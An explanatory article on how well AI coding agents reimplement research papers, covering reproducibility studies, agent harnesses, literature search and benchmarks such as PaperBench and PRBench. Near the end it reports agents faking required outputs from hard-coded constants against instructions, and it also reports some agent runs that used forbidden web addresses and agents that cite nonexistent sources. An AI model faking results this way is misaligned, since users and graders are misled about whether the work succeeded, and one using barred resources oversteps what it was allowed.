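# Can AI coding agents implement research papers end to end, and what is left for engineers?

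## What does implementing a paper end to end involve?

Implementing a machine-learning paper means writing working code for the method it describes, then checking that the code reproduces the reported result. Researchers do this to test a claim or build on it, and companies do it to use a new method in their products. People used to do all of this work themselves, but they can now hand some or all of it to a coding agent, which is a language model that works towards a stated goal over many steps by reading files, writing code, running commands and acting on the output. An agent works end to end when it gets from the paper to a checked result without a person doing any of the steps between. Deploying the result to users is a separate task.

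### What a paper contains and what it leaves out

A typical paper of this kind proposes a method (an algorithm, a model design, a way of training), describes an experiment that compares it with older ones, and reports a numerical result, such as an accuracy or a speed-up. That result is the paper's evidence for the method and a target for anyone who reimplements it.

Papers rarely describe their methods completely. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) lists what had stopped him during years of rebuilding other people's methods: ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations printed without the derivatives that training requires, and missing hyperparameters, the settings a person fixes before training starts. He compiled the list from memory, having kept no record of causes at the time. Missing hyperparameters are especially awkward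 because the new code can match the paper's description in every respect and still fail to reproduce its result over a setting that seemed too minor to print.

Many authors also release code, data and sometimes the trained model with the paper. These help, though less than one might expect. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) examined 1,008 GitHub repositories linked from papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. About 95% had a readme file. Only about half had a licence, without which GitHub's terms let other people view and copy a project but do little else with it. Only 39.2% had one of the two standard files that list the other software the code needs, though more probably document it, since authors can put the same list elsewhere. About a quarter had packaged their code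 for easy installation, and few had automated tests.

### From paper to product

Someone who wants to use a published method goes through roughly these stages:

1. Find a paper whose method suits the problem.
2. Read it, and work out what the authors did.
3. Fill in what the paper omits, from the released code, from earlier papers, by asking the authors or by guessing.
4. Write the code.
5. Run the experiment.
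6. Compare the result with the reported number.
7. Adapt the method to a new setting, such as a company's own data or, in robotics, a physical machine in place of a simulator (sim-to-real transfer).
8. Deploy it where users or customers depend on it.
9. Maintain it as the data, the hardware and the surrounding software change.

Engineers don't work through these stages strictly in order. When a number comes out wrong at stage 6, they go back to stage 3 or 4, often many times. Each later section examines one or more of these stages.

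Before agents, research engineers and software engineers shared most of the steps. Research engineers read the papers, guessed at missing details, wrote to authors and ran experiments until they reproduced the reported result or gave up. Software engineers took over once other people needed to use the code. They wrote tests, packaged the code, connected it to existing systems and fixed it when changes elsewhere broke it. In small teams, one person did both jobs.

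### Rerunning, reimplementing, productising

People use "implementing a paper" to mean three jobs of very different difficulty. Speculative decoding, a technique for making large language models answer faster, illustrates the differences.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer has to read all of the model's weights from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A much smaller model guesses the next few tokens, the large model checks all the guesses in parallel, and the computer keeps the ones that pass. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) reports that the original 2022 paper showed speed-ups of about two to three times on translation and summarisation, with a guarantee that the method leaves the output's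 probability distribution unchanged. In one translation test, pairing an 11-billion-parameter model with a 60-million-parameter model made it about three times as fast.

To rerun such a paper, an engineer runs the translation test with the original code and the same two models, and checks for a speed-up of about three times. Most of the effort goes into installation. A successful rerun shows that the code produces the speed-up, but not that the paper describes the code accurately.

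To reimplement it, the engineer writes the method from the paper, without the authors' code. The rule for checking the small model's guesses is easy to get wrong. The rule in the 2022 paper keeps a guessed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p is the large model's probability for that token and q the small model's. If it rejects the guess, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). A more obvious rule draws a token from each model and keeps the guess if the two agree. That also gives correct text, but it can lose nearly all the speedup. Leviathan and colleagues give the example of two identical models that choose evenly among the same hundred options. The obvious rule keeps one guess in a hundred on average, while the paper's rule keeps every guess because p equals q everywhere. An engineer who coded the obvious rule would see correct output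 and hardly any speedup, and might well blame the paper.

Comparing outputs word for word would not show whether a reimplementation is correct, because an unmodified model can answer the same prompts differently when the batch size changes. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that such a model's answers averaged 737 tokens when it handled requests one at a time and 674 when it handled 32 at once. They attribute the difference to how graphics processors (GPUs) round and order arithmetic.

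Productising a method means turning it into something that users or customers can rely on, and keeping it working. A commercial service answers many people at once, but most earlier tests of speculative decoding had used research prototypes, often with a single request at a time. Liu and colleagues therefore measured several variants inside vLLM, a widely used production system for running language models. The speed-up from one variant, EAGLE, on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the batch grew from 1 request to 128, because a busy processor has no spare capacity for guesses that turn out wrong. The prototype results are still valid, but for conditions that a commercial service seldom meets.

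The engineering changes as well. LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025) describes how a later variant, EAGLE-3, reached Google's cloud platform Vertex AI. The work involved cleaning data, computing embeddings (numerical representations of the text), training a small add-on to the main model that does the guessing, and serving the whole system at scale. Google also uses speculative decoding in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, where engineers keep adding optimisations.

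### How often people succeed

Agents' results at reimplementing papers are hard to interpret without a human baseline, which Raff's study provides. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without using the authors' code, and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. He counted a paper as reproduced if code he had written himself confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He allowed some leeway in judging claims, accepting a 300-fold speed-up where a paper claimed 700-fold and, as a last resort, a figure within 10% of the published one. He reproduced 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5%.

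Clear writing mattered most among the papers' own properties. He reproduced every paper that he needed to read only once before writing the code, and he did better with papers that stated their hyperparameters. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. He worked without the authors' code, and whether they had released it made no significant difference to his success.

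Raff emailed authors about 50 of the papers he tried to reproduce. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers for which he got a reply, and 1 of the 24 for which he didn't. The replies surely helped to some extent, but Raff allows that getting one may also have kept him motivated, and authors who answer strangers may write more careful papers in the first place. His totals imply that he reproduced 139 of the other 205 papers, about 68%, compared with 23 of the 50 he emailed about, presumably because he emailed when he was stuck.

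The 63.5% success rate comes from one person's attempts. Much of the work was for his own software library, and some of the methods were so familiar that lecture notes could fill gaps in the papers, which pushes the rate up. But he also failed with every Bayesian paper he tried, which lowers it, and he attributes those failures to his own background rather than to the field. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an essay for general readers in The Gradient, he treats his success rate as a lower bound. The sample stops in 2017, so it doesn't include the papers on large language models that agents now face.

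Even so, the study shows that the paper may be at fault when an agent fails to rebuild a method. A specialist who could write to the authors still failed on more than a third of his attempts, and his longest success took four and a half years of on-and-off effort. A fair benchmark of reimplementation, such as PaperBench, has to use papers that somebody could rebuild from the materials the agent receives.

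### The working cycle of a coding agent

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka defines an agent as the system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment, and the harness as the scaffold that manages those calls.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one working cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. For a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, perhaps hundreds of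 times, until the model replies with a message and no further tool request.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the small example of asking its coding agent to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again, using each output to decide its next step.

The prompt grows with every step, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that this can lose detailed instructions from early on, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file. An agent that reads a paper on the first day and trains a model on the second may therefore be working from a summary of the paper, which is likely to leave out details such as a learning rate given in an appendix.

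The cycle also ends when the model treats the job as finished and stops calling tools. The basic loop doesn't compare the result with the number reported in the paper unless the agent does so on its own or an engineer has built in that check.

### Autoresearch

An autoresearch loop has the check built in. The agent proposes a change, runs the experiment, measures the result, keeps the change if it helps, and starts again. The name comes from *autoresearch*, a small code repository released in March 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla.

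The setup has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures results, and it stays fixed. The second holds the code that trains a small language model, and the agent may rewrite any of it, from the model's design to its settings. The third contains plain-text instructions, which the human writes and improves. Every training run lasts exactly five minutes. The agent then checks one number, the bits the trained model needs per byte of text held back from training, where lower is better. It keeps the change if this number improves and discards it otherwise. At about 12 runs an hour, the agent can do around 100 experiments overnight. The fixed run time makes it possible to compare very different changes, but only on the same machine.

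*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy left his agent running for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, said he had tried the loop overnight on his own model and gained 19% from 37 experiments.

Most of the ideas failed, but the loop worked because each failure took little time and was easy to recognise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the same properties of the design, in which each idea is judged by whether a single number fell and a time limit caps how long a bad idea can run. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of letting software search automatically for good model designs and settings. He answered that the older searches were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code,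 learns from earlier experiments and can consult the internet. Both sides have a point, since the loop is old but the kind of system proposing the changes is new.

It is more difficult to tell how much of the success comes from the model and how much from the harness. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) notes that the fixed cycles and specialised roles in purpose-built research systems can make an agent more reliable, but also make it harder to see what the model itself contributes. The same caution applies to any score an agent gets for implementing a paper, since the score depends on both the model and the harness.

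Karpathy's agent also started with 630 lines of working code and a metric that a person had already chosen. An agent that starts with a research problem instead has to find the right paper, then work out from the text what to build and which number to aim for.

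## Can agents find the right paper and read it correctly?

An agent that codes well can still implement the wrong method if it can't find a suitable paper and understand it. It may need these skills at any point in a project, and some agents look up papers in the middle of robot experiments. Researchers have tested search and reading separately from coding, and the results vary widely by task.

### Searching the literature

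Most search tests measure recall, the share of the relevant papers that an agent finds. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 1,111 computer-science queries, each with 5 to 200 relevant papers. Google Scholar returned about 10% of the relevant papers. The best search agent, PaperScout, found 35% by searching repeatedly and following citations. On a separate set of 100 queries that PhD researchers had checked, GPT-5.6-Sol found 65%. It looked at about 1,100 candidate papers per query, more than twice as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 42%.

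The wording of the request made a large difference. GPT-5.6-Sol found 82% of the papers when a query named a dataset or an experimental setting, but only 41% when it excluded something. One query was for work on remote replication (keeping copies of data at a distant site) but not on local replication. Three search agents treated the excluded topic as a keyword and found none of the eight correct papers. Another query was for evidence that autonomous robots outperform robots controlled remotely by humans. The agents found papers on the topic but none of the nine that made the comparison. Engineers often need exclusions, such as a method that works without labelled data, so this weakness probably matters in practice.

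An engineer who has a problem but no method in mind faces a harder search, because the useful papers may not use the same terms as the problem. In *INSPIRE*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each of 476 computer-science papers as a problem with the solution removed. The agent could search only papers that had appeared at least three months before the original, and could submit at most ten. Ding and colleagues counted how many of the submitted papers the original had built on. Claude Opus 5 found at least one such paper for 72.3% of the problems, but three or more for only 32.1%.

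Most of the loss came from papers the searches never found, rather than papers the agent saw and rejected. Depending on the model, the searches found no relevant papers for 17% to 56% of the problems. More searching didn't fix this. Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 35 calls per problem, compared with 21 for Opus 5, but its overall score was little more than half as high. The test is somewhat unfair to agents because a problem can have several good solutions, but only the one the original authors chose earns credit.

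Agents are much better at finding the source of one specific fact than at finding all the papers that match a description. In *AstaBench*, a set of research tasks for agents (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), the best system scored 90.7 out of 100 at finding the biology paper that answers a given question, but 39.7 at finding the papers that match a computer-science request. The best score for writing answers to research questions from the literature was about 88. The Allen Institute for AI, which runs the benchmark, has since tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Its *AstaBench update* (2026) reports substantial gains in coding but only moderate ones in literature tasks.

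Low recall figures need some care because the answer keys are imperfect. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents, which search over many steps and write a long report, found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited. In a retest, the best of three newer agents found 25.1%. But authors also cite papers that have little to do with their topic. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a language model judged only 51% of the papers people had cited to be at least moderately relevant, against 86–88% of those chosen by the best automated rankers. The model may have favoured obvious matches of topic, so the true gap could be smaller. An engineer usually needs one suitable method rather than a complete list, but a better method may be among the papers the agent missed.

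Agents also cite sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links that ten models and agents, now at least a generation old, gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for deep research agents and 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. Giving three models a tool for checking links cut their dead links to under 1%.

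Human authors also miss invented references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 100 invented references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and 66% of those references were complete fabrications. An invented paper is a small problem for someone who wants to implement a method, because there is nothing to download. A real paper that lacks the method the agent attributed to it can waste days, and a link checker won't catch the error.

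### Why a clear paper can leave the program open

A paper only has to give enough detail for readers to follow its argument, but a program can't run until every value and operation is specified. An engineer who understands every sentence of a paper will therefore still find points where several different programs would match the text.

A paper may name the training algorithm but not the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. The code then runs with the software library's default, which nobody chose for this method. The paper may also name a public dataset without mentioning that the authors removed short records first, so the engineer trains on different data. If a formula adds up the error over a batch of examples, the authors' code may or may not divide by the number of examples. Under ordinary gradient descent with 64 examples per batch, leaving out the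 division makes every step 64 times larger. The missing detail may be in an appendix or only in the released code, so an agent that works only from the main text has to guess.

These guesses compound. Five gaps with two plausible options each allow 32 different programs. An engineer who guesses right 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting all five right.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAMBIG*, propose a test for whether a description is ready for coding. A description fails if two competent people could make materially different choices about the core method, with no evidence for which one the authors intended. They collected 163 real gaps from GitHub discussions and reproducibility reports, and made another 497, each by altering one detail in a complete description. In one case, the phrase "activated parameters" leaves the size of a comparison network undetermined.

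A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. A paper proposes a layer made of eight small networks, each with one million parameters. For each token, the layer uses only two of the eight. The authors write that they compared it with a plain network "with the same number of activated parameters". The engineer now has to set the size of the plain network, and either of these lines is defensible:

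```
baseline_size = 2 * 1_000_000   # parameters used for one token
baseline_size = 8 * 1_000_000   # parameters used over a whole text
```

Two million is the number of parameters active for any one token, and matching it gives two layers that do about the same amount of arithmetic. Eight million is the number used across all tokens, since different tokens go to different networks, and matching it gives two layers that take up about the same memory. The new layer will probably look better against the smaller plain network, so an engineer who built the larger one might conclude that the paper's advantage had disappeared. If the paper reports the plain network's score, the engineer can use an extra training run to try both sizes and see which comes closer. If it doesn't, the only way to find out which size was meant is to ask the authors or check their code.

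### When the paper and the code disagree

Released code settles such questions only if it matches the paper. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) describes a case where it doesn't. In that case, the paper's method adjusts a signal f inside a neural network by computing σ·f + μ, where two small networks supply σ and μ. The released code first passes σ and μ through a sigmoid, which limits both to between 0 and 1. It can therefore only shrink the signal and shift it up, while code that follows the paper could also amplify the signal, reverse its sign or shift it down.

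Baumgärtner and Gurevych gathered 92 real mismatches between papers and their code from GitHub issues and reproducibility reports, and had GPT-5 create 543 more by altering the code of real projects. They then gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked for a list of mismatches. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. But most of the mismatches the models reported were genuine. For 20 papers, the researchers checked by hand the reported mismatches that weren't in their answer key, and confirmed 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's. So a reported mismatch is worth taking seriously, but an empty list doesn't prove that the code is faithful. Each model had one pass over the text and couldn't run the code. Newer models have also replaced all the leading ones since, so current agents may do better.

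Models were best at finding steps that the paper describes but the code lacks, and worst at finding steps that are in the code but missing from the paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych explain that the paper works as a specification when the code lacks a step, because everything in the paper should also be in the code. When the paper lacks a step, the model has to decide which of the many undocumented lines matter to the method and which are routine engineering. An agent that rebuilds a method from the paper alone needs the undocumented steps that matter.

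### How much released code and data help people

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much released code and data help human researchers reproduce papers. The team selected 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight because they couldn't obtain the data or hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers with both code and data (86%) and five of the 15 with data alone (33%).

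These are small samples, and one more failure in the group with code would have cut 86% to 71%. A paper also counted as partly reproduced if just one of its experiments matched. Authors who release code may be more careful, which would make the code seem more helpful than it is. But Raff, who worked without the authors' code, did no better when they had released it, which is evidence against that explanation. Taking the two studies together, code most likely helps because people read it and run it. Agents seem to benefit in the same way, since *RECLAIM* (2026) reports that they reproduce far fewer papers when the code is missing.

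Gundersen and colleagues also recorded what made the papers hard to reproduce. Twelve of the 22 papers described the implementation ambiguously, six left out settings such as hyperparameters, and four relied on preprocessed data that the authors hadn't shared. Some of the less common problems did the most damage. The team reproduced about two-thirds of the papers with missing settings, at least in part, but none of the five whose dataset differed from the version online and none of the four that didn't explain how the authors had divided the data for training and testing. Untidy, poorly documented or incomplete code made little difference as long as people could read what was there.

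### Do the gaps lie in the papers or in the reading?

Some evidence suggests that models now read papers well enough and that the remaining gaps are in the papers. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 economics and political science papers, but not the results or the original code. Human replicators had already confirmed all 48. For the three best agents, 85% to 91% of the recomputed coefficients had the same sign as the published ones. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a harness called OpenCode, got more than 80% of them within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, a conventional margin for statistical noise.

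Where the numbers differed, Kohler and colleagues had a language model compare the agent's program with the original and trace the cause. Most errors came from papers that described their methods incompletely or contradicted their own code, and fewer came from agents that misunderstood or ignored the description. This breakdown depends on the model having traced the causes correctly. Regressions in standard statistical software have fewer settings to choose than neural network training, so machine-learning papers probably leave more to guess.

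Other evidence suggests that agents fill gaps without noticing them. Ma and colleagues gave 13 models descriptions that each contained one gap and asked them to identify it. GPT-5.6-Sol did best, but it recovered only 9.6% of the real gaps, averaged across categories, when it also had to assign each gap to the right category. Without that requirement, its accuracy across all real cases rose from 16.0% to 40.5%, so it still missed more than half of the gaps even though its instructions told it to look for one. Two machine-learning researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 92% of them to be genuine gaps. Once GPT-5.6-Sol knew what the gap was, it asked a useful question or named the right place to look in 80.6% of cases.

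Both views can be right, because one is about where the gaps come from and the other is about whether an agent notices them. The evidence for the first is fairly good, at least in fields with standardised methods. The evidence for the second is less direct, because looking for gaps in a description is a different task from noticing them while writing code. An agent writing code reaches each gap at the line that needs a value, which may make the gap easier to notice. But the agent is trying to produce working code, and a plausible default is usually available, so it may still miss the gap.

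Noticing the gap is very useful. When Ma and colleagues supplied the missing detail, the share of descriptions ready for coding rose from 14% to 98%. An agent can sometimes find the detail in the released code. It can also check the code of related papers, as does AutoReproduce, one of the comparison systems in *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026). If neither has the answer, someone has to write to the authors.

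## How much of a paper can agents rebuild without the authors' code?

Agents can now write most of the code for a machine-learning paper without seeing the authors' version. There is much less evidence that this code produces the paper's results. The main test of both is PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Developers still report new models' scores on it.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, all of which the organisers had selected for a talk or a spotlight. The papers cover 12 of the conference's topics, including reinforcement learning, language models and probabilistic methods.

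### What the agent gets and what it hands in

The agent receives the paper and clarifications that the test's designers obtained from the authors. These fill some gaps where the agent would otherwise have to guess, so the task is easier than working from the published paper alone.

The agent must write all the code itself, including one script that runs everything needed to reproduce the results. It may browse the web but not open the authors' code or anyone else's reimplementation. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and gave a score of zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used one.

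When the agent finishes, the testers copy its work to a fresh machine with one GPU and run the script. Only output from this rerun counts as a reproduced result, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off numbers it typed in by hand. The testers let each script run for up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took five and a half minutes on average, so most agents had probably skipped or shrunk the papers' longer experiments.

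### How the score works

A grader then marks the work against a checklist that the agent never sees. Each checklist took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 items, each narrow enough that an expert who knows the paper could check it in under 15 minutes. The longest checklist has about 27 times as many items as the shortest, but the headline score is an average over papers, so every paper counts equally.

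There are three kinds of item. A code item passes if the agent's source code appears to implement some part of the method correctly. An execution item passes if the rerun carried out a particular step, such as evaluating the method on every dataset in a table. A result item passes if the output supports one of the paper's findings. For example, one result item requires the output to show that removing a term from a forecasting method lowers its average score in every set-up. An agent can pass it with different numbers from the paper's, as long as the effect goes the same way.

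Replicating a paper means matching its results, but Starace and colleagues also graded other items so that an agent that gets partway earns partial credit.

The items form a tree. Each item scores 1 or 0, and each parent scores the weighted average of its children:

```
parent = (w1*s1 + w2*s2 + ...) / (w1 + w2 + ...)
```

Here s is a child's score and w is its weight, which reflects how important that part is to the paper rather than how hard it is to build. The score at the top of the tree is the paper's rubric score.

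Speculative decoding, in which a large model checks the guesses of a small one, can serve as an example. Suppose an agent rebuilds it and gets the rule for keeping guesses right, but draws the replacement for a rejected guess from the wrong distribution. Its timing test runs, but shows a speed-up of only 1.4 times where the paper reports about three. An invented checklist might look like this:

```
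Method (weight 2)
    keeps a guess with probability min(1, p/q)    code        weight 3   pass
    draws replacements in proportion to
      max(0, p - q)                               code        weight 1   fail

Translation speed test (weight 3)
    code times the model with and without
      the method                                  code        weight 1   pass
    timing test has run and recorded its times    execution   weight 1   pass
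    method is about three times as fast           result      weight 2   fail
```

The method branch scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75. The speed branch scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.50. The whole attempt scores (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.50) / 5 = 0.60, or 60%, even though the agent's program generates text with the wrong probabilities and doesn't achieve the speed-up that is the paper's main point. *RECLAIM* counts the papers whose results an agent recovers, so it would count this attempt as a failure.

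### The code-only variant

A 12-hour run of the full test with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Starace and colleagues therefore also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only the code items. It needs no GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66.

If we remove the execution and result items from the example and keep the other weights the same, the speed branch gets a perfect score. The total for the same work rises from 60% to (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 90%.

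With one harness, o1 scored 43.4% on the code-only variant and 24.4% on the full test. The two scores were only weakly correlated (r = 0.48), and Starace and colleagues recommend the code-only variant as a noisy first indication. They point out that nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it.

### How reliable is the grader?

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work. The judge marks one checklist item at a time, using the paper, the checklist and the agent's files. A whole submission is often too long for it to read, in which case it gets only the ten most relevant files.

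The researchers tested the judge by comparing its marks with those of people who graded attempts at five papers item by item. The judge they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed with the human graders on 83% of items, where random marking would agree on about half. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were right with the share of true passes it found, was also 0.83. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper.

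So the judge got about one item in six wrong. In a checklist with hundreds of items, many of those mistakes will cancel out if the judge is as likely to be too harsh as too generous, but not if it tends to pass code that merely looks right. Agents have become very good at writing code that looks right. Starace and colleagues left testing judges on deliberately deceptive submissions to later work.

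### The first results, and the comparison with people

The best agent in the main 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Each agent had up to 12 hours and one GPU, and made three attempts at each paper. Every model except Claude often stopped early, having decided that it had finished or that it faced a problem it couldn't solve.

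Starace and colleagues then tried a harness that removed the model's option to stop and told it to work in small steps. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, so changing the harness reversed the order of the two best models. Other teams have since built harnesses to raise PaperBench scores.

For a human baseline, OpenAI recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people attempted each of four papers, and OpenAI assigned participants to the papers they felt most confident about. The participants had the same materials as the agents and, in most cases, the same type of GPU. They worked part-time over four weeks, and after the first week only the best attempt on each paper continued.

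On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. (The fourth attempt ended at 24 hours.) o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it improved little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

The comparison favours the people in one respect, because it uses the best of three human attempts but an average of o1's runs. Participants could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so it doesn't measure unaided human work, and it covers only three papers. The 41.4% may be most useful for how low it is. Specialists worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants and get clarifications from the authors, yet they satisfied less than half of the checklist in 48 hours. Raff's higher success rate doesn't contradict this, because he counted whole papers and had no 48-hour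 limit.

### Scores since 2025

OpenAI has continued to use PaperBench for its own models, but with a different selection of papers. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, it used the ten of the 20 papers that needed less than 10 gigabytes of outside data each. The agent made one attempt per paper and couldn't browse the web. GPT-5.2 came within one percentage point of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then the company's best model on the test. In the same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than both. Based on PaperBench and three other tests, it concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex was still below the level of a good mid-career research engineer.

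Other developers report much higher scores, but on the code-only variant. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI gives its model 63.5%, averaged over five runs. It also tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 72.9%, and GPT-5.2, which scored 63.7%. In August 2026 Qwen, the model team at Alibaba, reported 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.5%, Claude Fable 5 at 88.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.3%. Qwen labels this row of its results table "PaperBench" and notes in a footnote that the test was code-only.

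Qwen used the same harness and time limit as the original study, but a different variant and judge, and Moonshot AI states few of its settings:

| Report | Model and score | Variant | Papers | Harness | Time limit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21.0% | Full | 20 | BasicAgent | 12 hours | o3-mini |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Kimi K2.5, 63.5% | Code-only | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
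| Qwen | Qwen3.8-Max, 93.0% | Code-only | Not stated | BasicAgent | 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 |

BasicAgent is the original study's simple harness, which lets the model stop at any time. Academic studies add other versions. For example, *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a smaller official subset of the code-only papers, with o3-mini as the judge and a one-hour limit.

Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0% therefore can't be compared directly with the earlier agent score of 21% or the PhDs' 41.4%. Unlike Qwen's code, the PhDs' code had to run and produce the right results. The nearest 2025 equivalent of Qwen's score is o1's 43.4% on the code-only variant. Those two scores come from different harnesses and judges, but a 50-point gap is probably too wide for that to explain, so most of it is likely real progress in writing code.

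It is harder to estimate how the newest models would score on the full test. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results, in which the full score is 0.45 times the code-only score plus 5 percentage points. By that formula, a code-only score of 93% corresponds to about 47% on the full test. I would not put much weight on this estimate, because o1 is a much weaker model that rarely used its time well, and newer agents are probably better at running the code they write.

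Even on the code items, a model may do well partly because it saw the material in training. The 20 papers date from 2024, and the authors' code is online for almost all of them. Starace and colleagues thought the models of early 2025 were too old to have learned much from it, but warned that later ones might have memorised solutions. The checklists are public too, so a newer model could have trained on both the authors' code and the marking scheme, and blocking the authors' repository during the test doesn't prevent that. Qwen's previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 64.8% in the same table. Better engineering, training on similar tasks and familiarity with these papers could each have contributed to the 28-point rise.

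The differences between the leading models are also too small to mean much. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol are 2.5 points apart, and a judge with a slight preference for one model's style of code could reverse their order.

### A test that puts the numbers first

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) bases most of the score on the agent's results. Physicists from more than 20 research groups at Peking University chose 30 papers whose main results come from computation. They reproduced each paper themselves first, so they knew that the task was possible and what the right numbers were. They excluded papers that leave key steps to other publications and computations that take more than a few hours. The agent gets the paper and instructions, but no code.

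A grading agent compares the submission with the physicists' code and data and gives four marks. They cover whether the agent understood the method, whether its code is correct, whether its numbers match, and whether it delivered every file. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% when Qiu and colleagues published the test in March 2026:

```
overall = 0.05*method + 0.30*code + 0.60*data + 0.05*completeness
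        = 0.05*78     + 0.30*43   + 0.60*21   + 0.05*92
        = 34
```

The agent described the methods well and submitted nearly everything, but most of its numbers were wrong. The same model scored 28.5% in OpenCode, another harness, and four open-weight models scored between 18% and 21%. Qiu and colleagues defined a complete success as scoring more than 90% on each of the four marks. They ran six agents three times on each paper and found no complete successes.

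Kimi K2.5 scored 63.5% on PaperBench's code items, but 22% for code and 20.6% overall on PRBench. The harnesses and graders differed, and physics simulation may be harder for these models than machine learning, which is more familiar to them. But part of the gap probably arises because PRBench's grader can compare a submission with working code and correct data, while a code-only judge has to decide whether a program would work just by reading it.

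Many of the physics errors were hard to spot by reading the code. In one task, a missing factor of i (the square root of −1) turned a whole array of results into invalid values. In another, the agent left out a routine step before a Fourier transform, which shifted a simulated laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds and left almost nothing in the window that the paper plots. A nuclear physics task required solving equations in which the particles and the field they create depend on each other, but the agent solved a simpler version with a fixed field. It got the total energies about right, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the tolerance was half a million.

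Agents also filled gaps in the papers with whatever was most common. One older paper used k for the strength of the force between quarks. The agent read it as κ, a different quantity that modern software uses, and mixed the two in its equations.

The most worrying failures involved invented data. In several tasks, an agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow convergence, and then produced the required files from a simple formula or fixed values. In one simulation of a quantum system, the plotting scripts drew decay curves with hard-coded constants instead of using the simulation's output. The instructions had forbidden this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of early instructions over a long run.

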